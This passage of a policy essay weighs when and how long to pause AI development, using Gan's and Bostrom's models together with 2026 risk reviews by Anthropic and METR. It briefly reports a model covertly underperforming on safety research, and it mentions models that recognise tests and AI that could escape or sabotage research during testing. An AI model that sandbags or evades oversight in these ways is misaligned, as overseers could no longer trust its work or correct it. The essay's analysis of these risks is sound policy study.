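Knowing that research is at least as productive as assumed, rather than only 0.69 times as productive, would therefore save customers about 9 percent of five years' services. That makes measuring safety productivity very valuable, and the work can start without a pause. Researchers could, for example, train models with hidden flaws and record what share of them each year's methods catch. This would be only a partial measure, because planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. A government that waited for a pause before trying to measure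 progress would have to choose the pause's length without knowing how productive safety research is.

### When people die during the wait

Gan counts lost services but not lost lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his early warnings about extinction from AI, counts lives instead. He points out that 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

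In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately then gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance of disaster is below 97 percent.

A moratorium is a choice about timing, so his second model is more relevant. Safety research lowers the risk while people wait, but some of them die before the launch. Let *p* be the initial risk and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

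(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Fall in the risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an earlier launch. If progress is very slow, deaths during the wait outweigh the small gain in safety, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. The best launch date is latest when progress is at an intermediate rate, because each year of research still helps but no single year is enough. But if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

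The pace of safety research may also change over time. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of human-level work across the board, because researchers could then examine the actual system and use its help. He supposes that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, after which the easy problems would run out. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to develop such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

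The conclusion largely follows from assuming a burst of progress. That assumption is reasonable, but if the hardest problems needed years of theory, a short late pause would end before researchers solved them.

Bostrom adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. A system with an 80 percent risk would almost never pass five such tests, but one with a 20 percent risk would do so about a third of the time. The tests can therefore catch a terrible system, but passing them doesn't show that a system is safe. With tests, the best plan is a rule about which results allow a launch, rather than a date fixed in advance.

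### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's model counts only the lives of people who already exist, so human extinction in the model is no worse than the deaths of everyone now living.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is infuriated by this choice, especially from a philosopher who helped found the modern concern for the far future. He also says the analysis largely ignores what people want, and he thinks most would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that the paper does not mention consent.

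Other critics point out that disaster could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Some also think the paper gives too little weight to other ways of extending life, which would make waiting less harmful.

Bostrom replies that he is not recommending this moral view as a whole. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. In some earlier papers he did the same for a view that gives full weight to future generations. He also argues that governments in practice do far more for their current citizens than for people who might live in future millennia. As for people wanting their children to survive, he says they also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He accepts that better medicine could justify a longer wait, and says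 the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

These are fair reasons for studying the assumption, but the answer still depends heavily on it. Suppose the benefit to future generations made avoiding catastrophe worth an extra 1,400 years of life per living person, and this value did not shrink during the wait. With a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to 17, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 8. If future generations counted for ten times as much, the best wait would be 39 years. Someone who expects humanity to last for many thousands of years could easily defend giving them that much weight. The model is therefore good for studying how the speed of research affects the best wait, but it is a poor guide to how many years to wait.

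### Is safety knowledge accumulating?

Nobody can yet quantify safety progress, but several findings from 2026 bear on whether a pause would produce any. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on what the company had written.

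In terms of Gan's model, the risk was low because *h*(*F*) was small, not because researchers had built up a large *S*. That kind of safety disappears as models improve. A pause would preserve it for a while, but the low risk does not show that researchers would be ready when the pause ended.

Researchers also need knowledge that carries over to new situations and stronger models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of the company's Claude models often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations, including that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

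These problems matter a great deal for a plan that starts with a year of research on weaker models. Gan finds that if half of the safety knowledge stops working on the way to the strongest model, learn-then-replay needs research to be more productive than assumed. Training that fails in a new situation is not quite the same as knowledge that fails on a new model, but it is a reason to doubt that everything researchers learn during a pause would still protect people years later.

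Researchers also hope AI will do much of the safety work, but OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did worse on some safety research without disclosing it.

Amodei is more hopeful, and thinks safety researchers can achieve far more with today's models than they could a few years ago. He may be right, but the same models also speed up capability research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help. There is no comparable estimate for safety research. If both kinds of research have doubled in speed, the company reaches each level of capability with no more safety knowledge than it would have had without the speedup.

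Outsiders can check little of this. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A pause that bound every competitor would weaken the reason for secrecy. Governments could require companies to publish such evidence as a condition of the pause, and more people could then work on interpreting it.

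Most of these findings are bad news. Learning that a method fails may justify a delay, but it does not make the next model safer until somebody has a better method. People waiting for a safeguard should therefore not count every new problem found as progress towards ending the pause.

### Early pauses and late ones

Many people who accept that safety research needs more time think an early pause would waste that time. They argue that researchers learn most from dangerous models, which don't exist yet. The AI Futures Project also thinks slowing down later is worth more, because the danger will be greater and smarter AIs can help with the research.

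Gan tests this argument by moving a 12-month pause to different dates. During the pause, the company switches from capability research to safety research. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if the company starts the pause immediately, at the Automated Coder milestone, or on the best date. Without a pause, the chance is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research on the final model | Early knowledge that still works on the final model | Risk if the pause starts at once | Best start | Risk with the best start |
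|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 15% | At once | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 15% | At once | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 31% | Month 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 30% | Month 9.2 | 27% |

In these cases, more productive research is not enough to justify delaying the pause, because early knowledge protects people during every later step, while knowledge gained in month nine comes too late for the first nine months. Delay noticeably lowers the risk only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also becomes less useful over time, and even then the reduction is only three percentage points. The findings about poor generalisation make this loss of usefulness more plausible, so the case for a later pause is not negligible.

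Bostrom gets a stronger result in favour of a late pause partly because, in his model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. Companies can therefore hurry towards the dangerous system without adding to the risk. Hurrying would be a mistake if a system could escape or sabotage research during testing. Gan counts the danger throughout development, which seems more realistic when companies already use unreleased models for their own research.

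A late pause, like any pause that waits for a trigger, works only if someone notices the trigger in time. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI covers the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, which carry three-quarters of the danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

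A risk ceiling can further narrow the choice of when to pause. Gan considers a case where research becomes three times as productive but half of early knowledge fades, with a looser ceiling of 15 percent a month. In that case, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 work. Earlier ones leave the final models too dangerous, and later ones start after the risk has passed the ceiling. Officials would have to recognise this window of about ten weeks and start the pause within it.

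An early pause could make a later one politically easier or harder. Bostrom worries that people will see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. The AI Futures Project expects early slowdowns to set a precedent and teach governments how to do them better. Both outcomes are plausible, and a small trial slowdown would provide some evidence about which is more likely.

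### Computing power that piles up

Chip factories would keep running during a pause on AI training, and researchers might keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ended, companies could use several years' worth of new chips and algorithms at once and advance faster than if nobody had stopped. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that society would have had no chance to adapt to weaker AI first. The AI Futures Project worries that the same thing could happen if an international agreement collapses.

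In Gan's model, however, extra computing power can make a pause safer even if researchers learn nothing. A company that pauses for a year at the start and then returns to its usual research share moves through the dangerous levels faster. It therefore spends less time with each dangerous model, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The same kind of pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8, because the model that keeps running during the pause is already too dangerous.

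This result depends on a step being equally dangerous however fast a company takes it. That is hard to believe, because rushed engineers have less time to test each new model. If faster steps are more dangerous, a sudden advance after the pause could cancel the benefit, so it would be unwise to count on these 4.7 points.

Learn-then-replay is a better answer to the objection. The company uses its extra computing power for safety research instead of speed, and capability rises no faster than it would have without the pause. Competing companies would be tempted to use everything they had accumulated, so a government that wants this result should include a limit on how fast development may resume in the exit condition.

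Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which chips and algorithms improve during a very long pause until people can build dangerous AI on ordinary consumer hardware, and no government could then stop them. A pause lasting decades would therefore probably have to restrict chips and algorithms too, which would make it much more intrusive.

### Rivals and secret projects

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would carry on. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies learn partly from American models and algorithms, so an American pause would slow them too. The United States could also resume development if China came close to catching up.

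This allows at most one year-long pause. In Gan's model, the limit applies to every milestone because a rival could overtake the leader at any of them. A country that used its whole lead on an early pause would have no lead left for a later one.

Falling behind is not necessarily more dangerous than racing. Suppose an immediate pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, as in the first row of the table above. Suppose also that a rival overtakes during the pause with probability *s* and then runs the same 75 percent risk the leader would have run at full speed. The total risk is 15 + 60*s* percent, which is never more than 75. With a more reckless rival that ran a 90 percent risk, the pause would be worse than racing only if the rival were more than 80 percent likely to overtake.

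This calculation covers only the loss of human control over AI. People who want their country to win the AI race often fear what a hostile government would do with AI it did control. That danger is serious, but safety research in the leading country would do little to reduce it. They need to say how much extra risk of losing control of AI they would accept to avoid that danger.

Secret projects could break an international agreement even if every government signed it. Bostrom also warns that an exemption for national security would push the work into military programmes, which would have less outside scrutiny and perhaps less competent alignment research. The AI Futures Project recommends developing hardware that can verify what data centres are doing, and acting early to keep large amounts of computing power from going unmonitored.

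A short pause could be useful even if inspectors did not find every hidden computer. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a secret project with 1 percent of a leading company's computing power would work a tenth as fast. It would make about five weeks' worth of the company's normal progress during a one-year pause, and about a year's worth during a ten-year pause. These rough figures suggest that secret work is a much bigger problem for a pause of decades than for one of months, though a stolen model or a lucky discovery could help such a project a great deal.

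A leading company could also pause alone. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it requires no new enforcement authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart. On Gan's numbers, a company with a three-month lead could halve the risk once if it put all its computing power into safety research, but getting below the risk ceiling would take almost six halvings.
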